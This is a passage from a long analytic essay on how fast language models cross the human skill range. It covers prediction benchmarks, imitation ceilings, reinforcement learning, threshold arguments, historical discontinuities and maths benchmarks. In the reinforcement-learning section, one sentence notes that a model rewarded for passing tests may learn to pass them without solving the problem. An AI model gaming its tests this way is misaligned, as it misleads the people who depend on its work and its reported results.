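In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested the claim that people are poor predictors of text. They paid 60 people to go through random passages from the web, guessing each token and seeing the right answer before guessing the next. Across 18,530 guesses, the participants' average accuracy was 29%. GPT-3 got 56% on the same collection of text. Even a model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every participant.

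Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap arises because tokens are often fragments of words. When the team counted only whole-word tokens, the gap shrank considerably.

Language models learn to give every possible token a sensible probability, which a single best guess doesn't fully test. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, so for a second experiment the team showed 54 people a passage and two candidate tokens, the real next token and one generated by a small model. The players said how likely each was to be the real one. The team estimated their loss from these answers, and it was worse than that of the smallest GPT-2. This result is less secure than the first experiment's, because players could choose from only 11 probabilities and some found the scoring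 hard to follow. Shlegeris and colleagues think it partly reflects how bad people are at stating probabilities.

These results fit poorly with the older estimate that people reach about 0.7 bits per character. At roughly four characters per token, GPT-3's loss is about 0.6 bits per character, so on the older estimate people were only slightly worse than GPT-3. But on either estimate, models had passed people at predicting text by 2020.

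Language models seem to have passed the human players at prediction without slowing down. The models behind Kaplan's scaling law ranged from well under a million parameters to 1.5 billion, and their loss fell smoothly across that range. If the players were typical, human level at prediction lies somewhere in it. This is good evidence against a slowdown at human level, but only for prediction.

### Why better prediction did not mean better work

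In 2019, GPT-2 was already better than people at predicting text, but it couldn't write a sensible page. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a model predicting text has to spread its probability over all the plausible ones. The model must also track features that don't affect whether a reader finds the text coherent.

Much of the models' advantage may also come from general knowledge, a possibility that *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises. For example, someone who has read most of the web will often know which surname follows a minor politician's first name. The paper adds that a model can predict text better than people do and still be bad at planning.

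In the paper's main experiment, several paths lead out from a central point. A model is given a list of all the links and the end point of one path, and must write out the path from the centre to that end. During training it is always given the correct path so far, so after the first step it only has to follow the links. Only the first step requires looking ahead, and the models never learned it. With five paths, they chose the right one about a fifth of the time. On a path of ten steps, such a model predicts 92% of the steps correctly but gets the whole path wrong four times out of five. The same networks succeeded when trained to write the path backwards from its end.

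Models passed human level at prediction years before they came near human level at useful work on most tasks. A smooth passage through the first level is only weak evidence about the second.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

Chess offers a more direct test because it has a measure of skill that doesn't depend on imitation. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of games from the website Lichess. The models saw only the moves and the result, not the rules or the board. Three models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The team then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its weaker levels.

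The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from, but only at a temperature near zero. Temperature controls how random a language model's choice of next token is. A model normally picks each token at random in proportion to the probabilities, but at a temperature near zero it almost always picks the most probable one.

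Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the rest divide evenly among six bad ones, 10% each. A model that imitates them perfectly, choosing each move as often as they do, plays the best move 40% of the time. If it always plays its top choice instead, it plays the best move every time. This amounts to taking a vote among the players, which the best move wins because the other votes are split among the six bad ones.

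Zhang and colleagues also prove that this step is necessary in their setting. Let R(f) be the average quality of the moves that player f makes. A perfect imitator of *k* players, choosing in proportion, scores

R(imitator) = (R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)) / k

and an average can't be higher than the best of the numbers that go into it.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them, probably because better players disagree less. In common positions, players' moves varied less at 1300 than at 1000, and less again at 1500. The mistakes that separate a 1000 player from a 1500 player are roughly random, but those that separate a 1500 player from a 2000 player tend to be shared by most players at that level, so a vote does not remove them.

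The gains over the best teacher were therefore about 500 points, about 200, and none. This pattern is some evidence for an imitation ceiling, but it could also reflect the limits of a small network playing without a board. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a larger network of the same general type, which did see the board, on positions that Stockfish had evaluated. The network reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess without searching ahead, so a network of this type can play very well if it has a much better teacher.

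Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can come up with solutions that a human expert could not.

#### Choosing and combining experts

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, studied other ways a model can outperform the sources it learns from. The researchers invented a world of fictional people and places, along with simulated experts who each knew part of it. They trained language models on what the experts wrote and then tested the models on facts about that world.

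When the experts made independent errors, voting let a model trained on 100 experts, who each knew only 20% of the facts, answer more than 80% of the questions correctly. Voting fails when non-experts share a misconception, but a model can still do well if people write more about subjects they know. With enough specialists, models got nearly everything right even though each specialist knew just 1% of the facts. A chatbot that knows both cryptography and international law benefits from the same effect.

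Combining knowledge was much harder. Some questions needed two facts that no single expert knew both of, such as where a person was born and who governs that place. The model had learned nearly all the separate facts but answered only 34% of these questions, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. Rewording the facts in many ways raised this to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate fact first raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues report that a larger model seemed to help little. They did not study the discovery of skills that none of the experts has.

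These results suggest that if imitation has a ceiling, it is probably near the level of the best experts, well above the average person. A model can outdo each of its sources by removing their random errors and combining their specialities. But neither method gets it past the best specialist in a narrow field, where a handful of people know something and everyone else makes the same mistake.

### Learning without human games

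In 2017, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained and compared two Go-playing networks of the same design. One learned to predict the moves of strong human players. The other, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

To improve, AlphaGo Zero needed to learn from moves slightly better than its network's own choices, and it found them by searching through future moves. Before each move, the program used the network to explore possible continuations, and the move it chose was usually better than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to choose that move without searching, and to predict who would win. The next search used the improved network and found even better moves.

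The network trained on human games was stronger at the start and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol.

DeepMind trained the original AlphaGo in a way closer to how developers now train language models. It first trained a network to imitate human moves, then had a copy of that network improve by playing against earlier versions of itself. Human data gave the copy a good start and did not hold it back afterwards, since it went on to win more than 80% of its games against the imitator.

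However, Go is an unusually favorable case because its rules are exact, a computer can easily play millions of games, and the winner is always clear.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A program can check a language model's answers on some tasks. It can compare the result of a maths problem with the known answer, run code against a set of tests, or verify a formal proof line by line. Developers use these checks for reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, the program marks each one, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

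This kind of training doesn't use human solutions. It reinforces any attempt that reaches the right answer, even by a route nobody has taken before. People still have to supply the problems and a way to check the answers, but they don't have to be able to solve the problems themselves. For example, anyone can check the factors of a number by multiplying them.

The method does depend on what the model could do beforehand. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts. In a batch of 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

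1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73%

so training usually has something to reinforce. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, the chance is less than one in ten thousand, and it learns almost nothing. Developers therefore want problems just beyond what the model can do reliably. As it masters those, harder ones come within reach.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that it had taken a model trained to predict text and trained it further on problems whose answers could be checked, without first giving it worked solutions to copy. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

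Much work has no such check. No program can decide whether an essay is insightful or a merger is wise. The outcome of a business plan takes years to become clear, depends partly on luck and happens only once. Developers therefore usually ask people to rate the model's answers, or train another model to predict the ratings. This brings back Ng's problem in a milder form, because most people can recognise a better joke than they can write. The model is then limited by the quality its raters can recognise, which is higher than the quality they can produce but is still a human limit.

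Even automated checks can be unreliable. Code can pass every test and still be wrong, and a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them without solving the problem.

### New ability, or ability drawn out

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes them more reliable at what they could already do. In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training, giving each many attempts at every problem. The trained models did better when only one attempt was counted, but the original models overtook them when dozens or hundreds were. The trained models seemed to have become more likely to produce solutions they could already find, but to have lost some of the rarer ones.

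The original models may have been guessing. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guesses at random 256 times has a 23% chance of hitting the right one. Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued in June 2025 that many of the original models' successes combined a correct answer with faulty reasoning, and that the trained models did better when the reasoning also had to be correct. But lucky guesses can't explain everything, because Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where it is hard to write a working program by chance.

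The length of training may matter too. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than was usual. They reported in May 2025 that it could solve some kinds of puzzle that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest.

In December 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue published an experiment that helps reconcile these findings. They built artificial reasoning problems to control exactly what a model had seen before reinforcement learning. The model gained real ability when the new problems were somewhat harder than those it had already learned, but little when they were too easy or much too hard. We would expect this from the arithmetic of rare successes, though the models were small and the problems simple.

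This dispute matters less for whether models can pass human level. If a model finds a proof beyond any mathematician once in a thousand attempts, training that only draws out existing ability is enough to make it superhuman. The Navier–Stokes proof is more direct evidence, since a model can't copy a proof that nobody has written. Mathematicians may yet find that it combines known ideas in new ways. It would then be less original, but still nearly as strong a counterexample to the view that models can only repeat what people have done.

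### Where a kink should appear

The two views make different predictions about the slope of progress near expert level. Suppose that imitating people adds *i* points of skill for each tenfold increase in effective compute, and that training on checked answers adds *c*. Suppose also that imitation stops helping at some level *T*, close to that of the best experts. Then

slope below *T* = *i* + *c*

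slope above *T* = *c*

and progress at *T* falls to *c* / (*i* + *c*) of its earlier pace. If imitation supplies 9 of every 10 points, the slope drops to a tenth. If it supplies 2 of every 10, the slope drops by a fifth, which would be hard to see in noisy data. Where all the gains come from checked answers, there is no kink at all.

A slowdown near the top of the human range can greatly lengthen the time models take to cross it. In the earlier example of contract negotiation, models gained 10 points a year and took 30 years to get from 300 to 600. If imitation supplied nine-tenths of that yearly gain and stopped helping at 540, models would reach 540 after 24 years and then need another 60 years to gain the last 60 points. In proofreading, where the range was only 300 to 304, the same slowdown at 303 would lengthen the crossing from five months to about 16 months.

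Both views are consistent with faster progress in mathematics and programming than in essay writing or management, because developers put more effort into subjects where they can check the answers. A constant difference in pace is therefore not evidence of a ceiling. The ceiling view predicts that progress on uncheckable work will slow as models approach the best experts, while progress on checkable work continues past that level. To test this, researchers would need to plot progress against inputs, using tests that can measure performance above expert level.

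Skills learned on checkable problems might also carry over to other work. If a model that learns to catch its own mistakes in algebra also gets better at catching them in legal arguments, then *c* is above zero even for legal work, and the kink there will be smaller than the ceiling view suggests. Studies that both train and test on mathematics can't measure this transfer.

The prediction is hardest to test where a slowdown is most likely. If experts can't reliably tell which of two superhuman legal strategies is better, they can't train a model to prefer the better one or score how often it does. Their ratings would level off near expert level whether or not the model had stopped improving. Outcomes such as cases won or profits earned would give a better test, but they take a long time to observe and depend on many things besides the quality of the advice.

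## Whether a hidden threshold could produce a jump

A hidden threshold is a level of some underlying ability past which many tasks become possible at once, with no earlier sign of this in the measured trend. Such a threshold would speed up progress near human level, whereas progress there will slow if models run short of things to learn from people.

Something like this happened to the record for crossing the Atlantic. Ocean liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when, in 1919, two British airmen flew across without stopping at roughly four times the speed of the best liner. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that planes had been improving gradually since 1903. The Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour. The fastest liners averaged that speed by 1909, so the plane would have been only about six years ahead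 of them if it could have crossed an ocean. But no plane could compete for the record until one could fly about 1,600 miles, so sixteen years of gains in speed showed up in the record all at once.

Anyone who plotted only crossing speeds would have had no warning, because range was the ability that mattered. People who expect a jump in AI near human level suspect that today's models also lack some ability that the usual benchmarks don't measure.

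### Turing's pile and Good's critical size

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) compared minds to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but if the pile is above a critical size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds were "sub-critical", meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were "super-critical" and could develop a whole theory from one idea. He asked whether a machine could be super-critical too, though he admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

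The arithmetic behind the comparison is simple. If each idea prompts *r* further ideas on average, and *r* is below 1, then one idea leads in the end to

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

ideas, counting itself. That comes to 2 ideas when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At 1 there is no limit. So a smooth rise in *r* produces an abrupt change in what a mind can do, but the totals also climb steeply beforehand, and someone who counted the ideas would have some warning.

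I. J. Good applied the idea of a critical size to machines in a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. In the passage that Shah and colleagues quote, the critical machine is one good enough to design a better machine, and Good supposed it might cost $100 million. Such a machine would speed up progress by adding to the inputs, whereas the other proposed thresholds would produce a jump even if inputs kept growing at their usual rate.

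### From chimpanzee to human

A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout. Yet humans have travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as sticks to catch termites. Yudkowsky and others infer that a modest improvement in a mind can enormously increase what it can do, and that this might also happen with AI.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the main reply, which is that natural selection favored surviving and getting on with others, not science or engineering as such. It is unclear whether early humans were far better at surviving and getting on with others than other apes were. An ability that nothing selects for can stay near zero for millions of years and then appear as a by-product of something else. AI developers, by contrast, test for useful abilities and train models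 to have them. If breeders had selected chimpanzees for engineering over the same period, some chimpanzees might well have reached a mediocre level.

Much of the human advantage also comes from groups, whose members use language to pass on what they learn. Each generation therefore starts with the discoveries of the last. This may be a threshold, since knowledge accumulates only if people pass on more than they lose. But language models learn from humanity's written knowledge from the start of training, so they already have most of this benefit.

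A comparable step in AI, tripling both a language model's size and its training text, takes about nine times the computation. GPT-4 probably used about sixty times as much computation as GPT-3, and the improvement was large but far smaller than the difference between an ape and a person. This suggests that increases of this size seldom produce such a leap, though it doesn't refute the argument from evolution, which needs only one.

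### Keeping a long task on course

Shah and colleagues find arguments about thresholds the most compelling of those for a future jump. Their example is a level of coherence in reasoning that makes very different abilities available at once. They don't describe a mechanism, but Turing's arithmetic suggests one if it is applied to mistakes instead of ideas.

In a long project, one mistake often causes others. A programmer who misreads a specification will write several functions that depend on the misreading. Suppose that each mistake a model makes leads, on average, to *r* more before the model finds and repairs it. At *r* = 0.95, one mistake leads to an average of 20 in total, counting the first, and then the chain ends. At *r* = 1.05, the mistakes can multiply until the project fails. A small improvement in self-correction could therefore take a model from projects of a few hours to projects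 of almost any length. Scores on benchmarks made of short tasks would barely change, because mistakes have little time to multiply in them.

If models had already crossed such a threshold, METR's time horizon would have jumped. Instead, it has kept doubling, from a few minutes to at least 16 hours. But METR's tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons, so a threshold that matters only for work lasting weeks would not show up in the data.

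There is also reason to expect models to cross this threshold gradually, because *r* surely differs between kinds of work. If it falls below 1 for routine programming years before it does for scientific research, models will cross the threshold in one field at a time.

Shah and colleagues also discuss asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which seems to have a threshold because it helps only models above a certain size. But that size is where written reasoning starts to score higher than direct answers, and average scores with written reasoning improve smoothly as models grow. They conclude that crossing thresholds will probably have little effect, mainly because other technologies also have thresholds and rarely improve in jumps.

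### Learning on the job

New employees often contribute little at first and become valuable as they learn how the firm works. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so unless someone gives it notes, it starts each job knowing no more about the firm than it did the last time. In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called this inability to learn on the job a central obstacle to replacing office workers and predicted a huge discontinuity in the value of models once developers overcame it.

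Copying would magnify the effect. If a thousand copies of a model worked in different offices and pooled what they learned, they would gain about 19 years of experience every week. This threshold would also be hidden from most benchmarks, which give a model an unfamiliar task and at most a few hours of work, so they can't show whether it would be better at the job after six months.

However, learning comes in degrees, and models can already use material in their prompts, keep notes and search records of earlier work. AI Impacts observes that although software can spread quickly to many machines, a new audio player usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. Similarly, a model that learns on the job would replace one that already keeps good notes. Patel himself later wrote that he expected this kind of learning to improve over several years rather than arrive in one step.

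A jump would require partial learning to be almost worthless. That is possible, because training a network on new material tends to damage what it already knows. If a model forgets as much as it learns, months of experience leave it no better off, but if it forgot slightly less, its gains would accumulate. A developer would notice whether gains were accumulating, however, by testing the model before and after a month of work.

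### Abrupt learning inside a training run

Researchers have observed abrupt learning in small networks. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks on arithmetic in which the numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. They showed one network half of all the division problems in a system of 97 numbers and kept the rest for testing. Within 1,000 training steps, the network correctly answered nearly all the problems it had seen, apparently by memorizing them. It did little better than chance on the unseen problems until about 100,000 steps, then improved, getting almost all of them right by close to a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed success "grokking".

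Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a similar network in 2023 and found that it added numbers by treating them as angles. The parts that did this had been forming gradually while the test score was flat, so the only warning of the score's later jump was inside the network. The score jumped when training removed the network's memorized answers.

Language models also undergo an abrupt change during training. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied induction heads, the parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" once, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". To measure how much models benefit from earlier text, the team compared the models' loss on the 500th token of a passage with their loss on the 50th. In models with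 more than one layer, the benefit rose sharply early in training, as the induction heads formed. The change also left a small bump in the overall loss curve.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a similar change in a model with 3.6 million parameters, which learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They trained it five times from different random starts, had it generate text throughout training, and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Around steps 230 to 250 of 600, the average length of its correct words began to rise steeply, from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. The variety of wrong words peaked at about the same time and then fell sharply. Neither the training loss nor the loss on held-out text showed an abrupt change.

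Hong and Hong argue that a strict scoring rule can't have caused the jump, because their measures are continuous. But they first sort every word into correct or incorrect, which is itself a strict rule, so steady gains in predicting letters could produce a similar curve. They also tested only one design on one small body of text.

None of these experiments found a large jump in a broad measure of ability, and they concern changes within a single training run. By the time a model is released, it has already formed its induction heads, as had the model before it. A jump between model generations would require a mechanism that forms only in networks above a certain size, as in the tiny addition models that learned longer sums only once they had enough layers or attention heads.

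### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts searched the history of technology to find out how often progress jumps. Its researchers collected about ninety suggestions, many from members of the public (AI Impacts, 2019). They looked for measures with enough historical data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In one example, a technology that had been improving by 2 units a year stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump counts as 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. They also judged by eye whether each jump clearly departed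 from the earlier trend.

They found 88 jumps, of which 39 were large. Only 14 of the large jumps were clear departures, and those 14 came from ten events. The table lists seven of the events.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
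| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

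Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, clear jump. The researchers looked where they expected to find jumps, so according to a comment on *a prior for technological discontinuities*, the search gives no evidence of how common jumps are in technology overall. AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound. Even among these trends, large, clear jumps occurred on average about once per thousand years of data, which would be a 1% chance per decade.

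Most of the jumps were in features of products, such as the size of a ship. The six trends that measured how well a product did its main job contained only two jumps, neither of them large. The ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contained no jump of ten years or more, and neither did the error rates in the ImageNet contest when AlexNet won it. General ability in AI is probably more like performance than like a feature such as size.

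These results are hard to apply to language models, partly because AI Impacts measured progress against time, so a sudden rise in spending can count as a jump. The United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on its first nuclear weapons, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The jump those weapons produced would look smaller if measured against spending, though spending alone hardly explains a factor of more than 2,000.

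The other difficulty is that AI progresses a great deal in ten years. If time horizons double every four months, they become a billion times longer over that period. A model that arrived one year ahead of the trend would have a horizon eight times as long as expected. That would astonish its users but fall far short of a jump by AI Impacts' standard.

### When separate advances average out

Shah and colleagues suggest why jumps are rare in fields where many people are working hard. Researchers divide a big problem into many smaller ones. If the solutions can substitute for each other, overall progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, whose fluctuations tend to cancel out. If the problem needs every part solved, the unsolved parts still limit overall progress after a breakthrough on one.

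Suppose each of 10 skills has a one-in-ten chance of appearing abruptly in the next model generation. On average one will appear, give or take about one, so some generations add none and others add two or three. With 1,000 skills, about 100 will appear, give or take 9 or 10. Each skill still appears abruptly, but the total rises by nearly the same amount with each generation.

This works only if the skills are mostly independent. If *n* contributions each vary with standard deviation σ, and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

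σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging more contributions reduces the variation that is independent between them, but not the variation they share. If the correlation between contributions is 0.25, the standard deviation of the average is always at least half that of a single contribution. A hidden threshold is an extreme case of shared variation, in which one missing ability holds back hundreds of tasks and they all improve together when a model gains it.

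Shah and colleagues use bottlenecks to explain why one breakthrough makes little difference. But a breakthrough on the last remaining bottleneck lets all the improvements it was holding back take effect, as happened when planes gained enough range to cross the Atlantic. If the last ability improves gradually and tasks tolerate small failures, overall performance will still rise without a jump, only faster than before. A jump is most likely when the last ability itself improves abruptly.

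The argument also weakens if someone finds a very different method. Shah and colleagues accept that a new way of training could follow its own scaling law and start well above the old one, though they think this unlikely. Past changes in design give some idea of how large such a jump might be. On published scaling curves, five fairly recent language model designs differ by only about sixfold in the computation they need to reach the same loss. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that is about nine months of progress. But researchers thought all five designs worth scaling up, and all five learn by predicting text, so this range may understate the effect of a very different method.

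### Christiano and Yudkowsky on continuity

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at some valuable task, someone will build one that is slightly worse, and people will already be using it. From this he forecast that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, but growth would still be much faster than it is now, when output takes more than twenty years to double.

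Yudkowsky disputed this view in a series of written discussions in late 2021. He accepted that a graph of loss might stay smooth even as the world ended, but objected that nobody knew where the important events lay on it. Moravec had predicted fairly accurately when a $10 million supercomputer would reach his estimate of the brain's computing power, but that date turned out to have no known connection to when machines would match people.

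One participant plotted results on a standard test of next-word prediction and found GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of the trend. Gwern replied that the model's importance had nothing to do with that result. Nobody looking at the curve in 2018 had predicted that a model of this size would pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern suspected that the curve was smooth because it added up hundreds or thousands of separate abrupt gains.

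Eric Michaud and colleagues later showed that this can happen. In 2023 they trained networks on a large set of small puzzles, some much more common than others. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, but they learned common puzzles before rare ones, so their average loss fell along a smooth curve like those that scaling laws describe.

If language models learn like this, both sides are partly right. Broad measures can keep improving smoothly, as Christiano expects, without showing which ability will come next. But a smooth total is evidence against all abilities jumping at once, because many of the separate gains would have to coincide.

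Christiano offered to predict benchmark scores or revenue and asked Yudkowsky to name any quantity in which he expected a break. Yudkowsky replied that the milestones he cared about were hard to define in advance. They did find one measurable disagreement, which was over whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard.

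Yudkowsky had the better forecast, but when one person thinks an event is twice as likely as the other does, its happening should only double the odds that the first person's view is right. Progress was faster than Christiano expected, but the result is poor evidence of a jump, because a DeepMind system had already come within a point of gold in 2024, though it used far more time than contestants get.

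### A jump in effects without a jump in ability

The effects of a technology can change suddenly even when its abilities do not. In 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten described a simple model of this on the blog Freedom to Tinker. People make errors on some task at a constant rate, while AI's error rate falls exponentially. A right answer is worth *R* and a wrong one *W*. If employers always use whichever is more accurate, the average value of a decision is

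V = R − (R − W) × (the lower of the two error rates)

Suppose a right answer is worth $100, a wrong answer is worth nothing, people are wrong 8% of the time, and AI's error rate halves every year.

| Year | AI's error rate | Value per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | $92 |
| 1 | 16% | $92 |
| 2 | 8% | $92 |
| 3 | 4% | $96 |
| 4 | 2% | $98 |
| 5 | 1% | $99 |

For two years AI improves quickly but adds no value on this task. In the year after it reaches human level, it adds half of all the value it ever will. The value curve has a kink at that point rather than a jump, but over several decades it would look like a single step. Felten did not take this as support for an intelligence explosion, because the gain on each task soon runs out.

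A wide range of human skill spreads the effect over many years. If the weakest people in the job make errors 16% of the time and the best 4%, AI starts adding value in year 1 by replacing the weakest, and doesn't beat the best until after year 3. Employers may also use a less accurate system because it is cheaper, or have it assist people before it can replace them. AI Impacts makes the point about assistance in reply to a similar argument, which is that a self-driving car safe enough to replace drivers will already be far better than them at noticing bicycles.

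Across an economy, these steps would normally come in different years, but a hidden threshold could bring them close together. If the same missing ability were all that kept AI from doing hundreds of jobs, AI might start to replace people in all of them within the same few years.

A jump in ability can also have little effect. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but according to Grace it ran at a loss for years and never filled its holds. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

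### Looking for a threshold in advance

Grace thinks someone could have predicted the jump in speed that came with intercontinental missiles. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel very fast to reach another continent, about 7,000 knots for the shortest Atlantic crossing by her estimate. The fastest planes that had carried a weapon across flew at about 290 knots. Rockets were gaining speed much faster than planes, so anyone who knew to follow both trends could have seen that the speed record would jump as soon as a rocket could make the crossing.

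For language models, researchers can monitor the proposed thresholds directly. They can estimate *r* by planting a mistake early in a long task and counting how many others follow. They can test whether a model is better at a job after a month than on the first day. They can also detect an ability while it is still rare by giving a model many attempts. A success rate of one in a thousand looks like zero on an ordinary benchmark, but 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. Testing models at closely spaced sizes helps too, since the two leaps from chance to above 90% that Shah and colleagues describe each followed an increase in training computation of roughly tenfold or more.

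Shah and colleagues warn that users could greatly improve models after release by discovering a new way to prompt or equip them. Tests before release would not have covered the resulting ability, and it would become available to everyone at about the same time.

Smooth progress so far makes a jump less likely, but by less than it may seem. If each generation of models had a 26% chance of a jump, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in ten generations. This calculation also assumes that the next generation is like the earlier ones. In 1918, eighty years of steady improvement in Atlantic crossings by ship gave no indication of how far a plane could fly.

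## How fast language models have passed measured human baselines

The most direct evidence of how quickly language models cross the human range comes from tests that both people and models have taken. On some of these tests, models went from beating almost nobody to beating almost everybody within a year. On others, they took several years or still score below the best people. Measuring the crossing time requires a human score from near the bottom of the range and another from near the top, but most benchmarks have only one human score, often from a handful of people.

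### From school problems to Olympiad gold

In October 2021, OpenAI's best system solved just over half of a set of grade-school word problems, all of which a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve. GPT-4 solved 92% of them in March 2023.

MATH, a collection of 12,500 harder problems from American high-school competitions, has better human baselines. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who published it in 2021, gave each of six university students 20 of the problems and an hour to solve them by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8 (40%). Two who liked it solved 14 and 15, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 (90%). The best language model at the time solved 6.9% of the test problems.

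Google's Minerva passed the first student in June 2022 with 50.3%, and OpenAI's o1 passed the medallist a little over two years later, in September 2024, with 94.8%. Passing the medallist would have taken longer if they had been given more time, because their two mistakes were arithmetic slips.

Odds (right answers divided by wrong ones) show more clearly than percentages whether progress slowed on the way, because percentages flatten near 100. The odds doubled about every four months until Minerva, every six months from then until an OpenAI system scored 78% in May 2023, and every seven months from then until o1. Progress slowed somewhat inside the human range, but its pace hardly changed after May 2023. The comparison slightly understates o1's improvement, because o1 gave one answer per problem, while the two earlier systems chose among many attempts.

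The Olympiad itself is much harder. Contestants have nine hours over two days to write full proofs for six problems. In July 2025, OpenAI and DeepMind systems each scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. About a tenth of the contestants, an elite group of teenagers, won gold, so the systems outscored most of them. Five contestants solved all six problems, while both systems failed on the last one.

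Public models were well behind the unreleased ones. In March 2025, Ivo Petrov and colleagues tested several public models on the problems from that year's United States math olympiad, and none in the first round of tests averaged as much as 5%. On the International Olympiad in July, the best public model scored 31%, too low for a bronze medal. Part of the apparent leap between March and July came from comparing public models with unreleased ones.

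Patel (2026) gives a widely quoted summary in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2024 they could barely solve any high-school competition problems, in 2025 they won Olympiad gold, and in 2026 one solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The summary is broadly right, but picking the weakest result of each early year makes progress look more sudden than it was. By the end of 2024, o1 had already placed among the top 500 students in an American olympiad qualifier.

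#### FrontierMath

When these tests became too easy, Epoch AI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. In 2025 it invited about 40 strong undergraduates and specialists to try 23 of the problems in eight teams. The average team solved 19% in four and a half hours, and the teams between them solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model, solved 22%. Teams with more time would surely have done better, because many of the problems take an expert hours or days.

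Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, has no human baseline of this kind. Its problems can take specialists weeks, and a mathematician from another field would probably solve almost none. The best model scored about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. This fourteen-month rise does not measure how long models took to cross the human range, because even the easiest Tier 4 problems are beyond nearly everyone.

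### Open problems in mathematics

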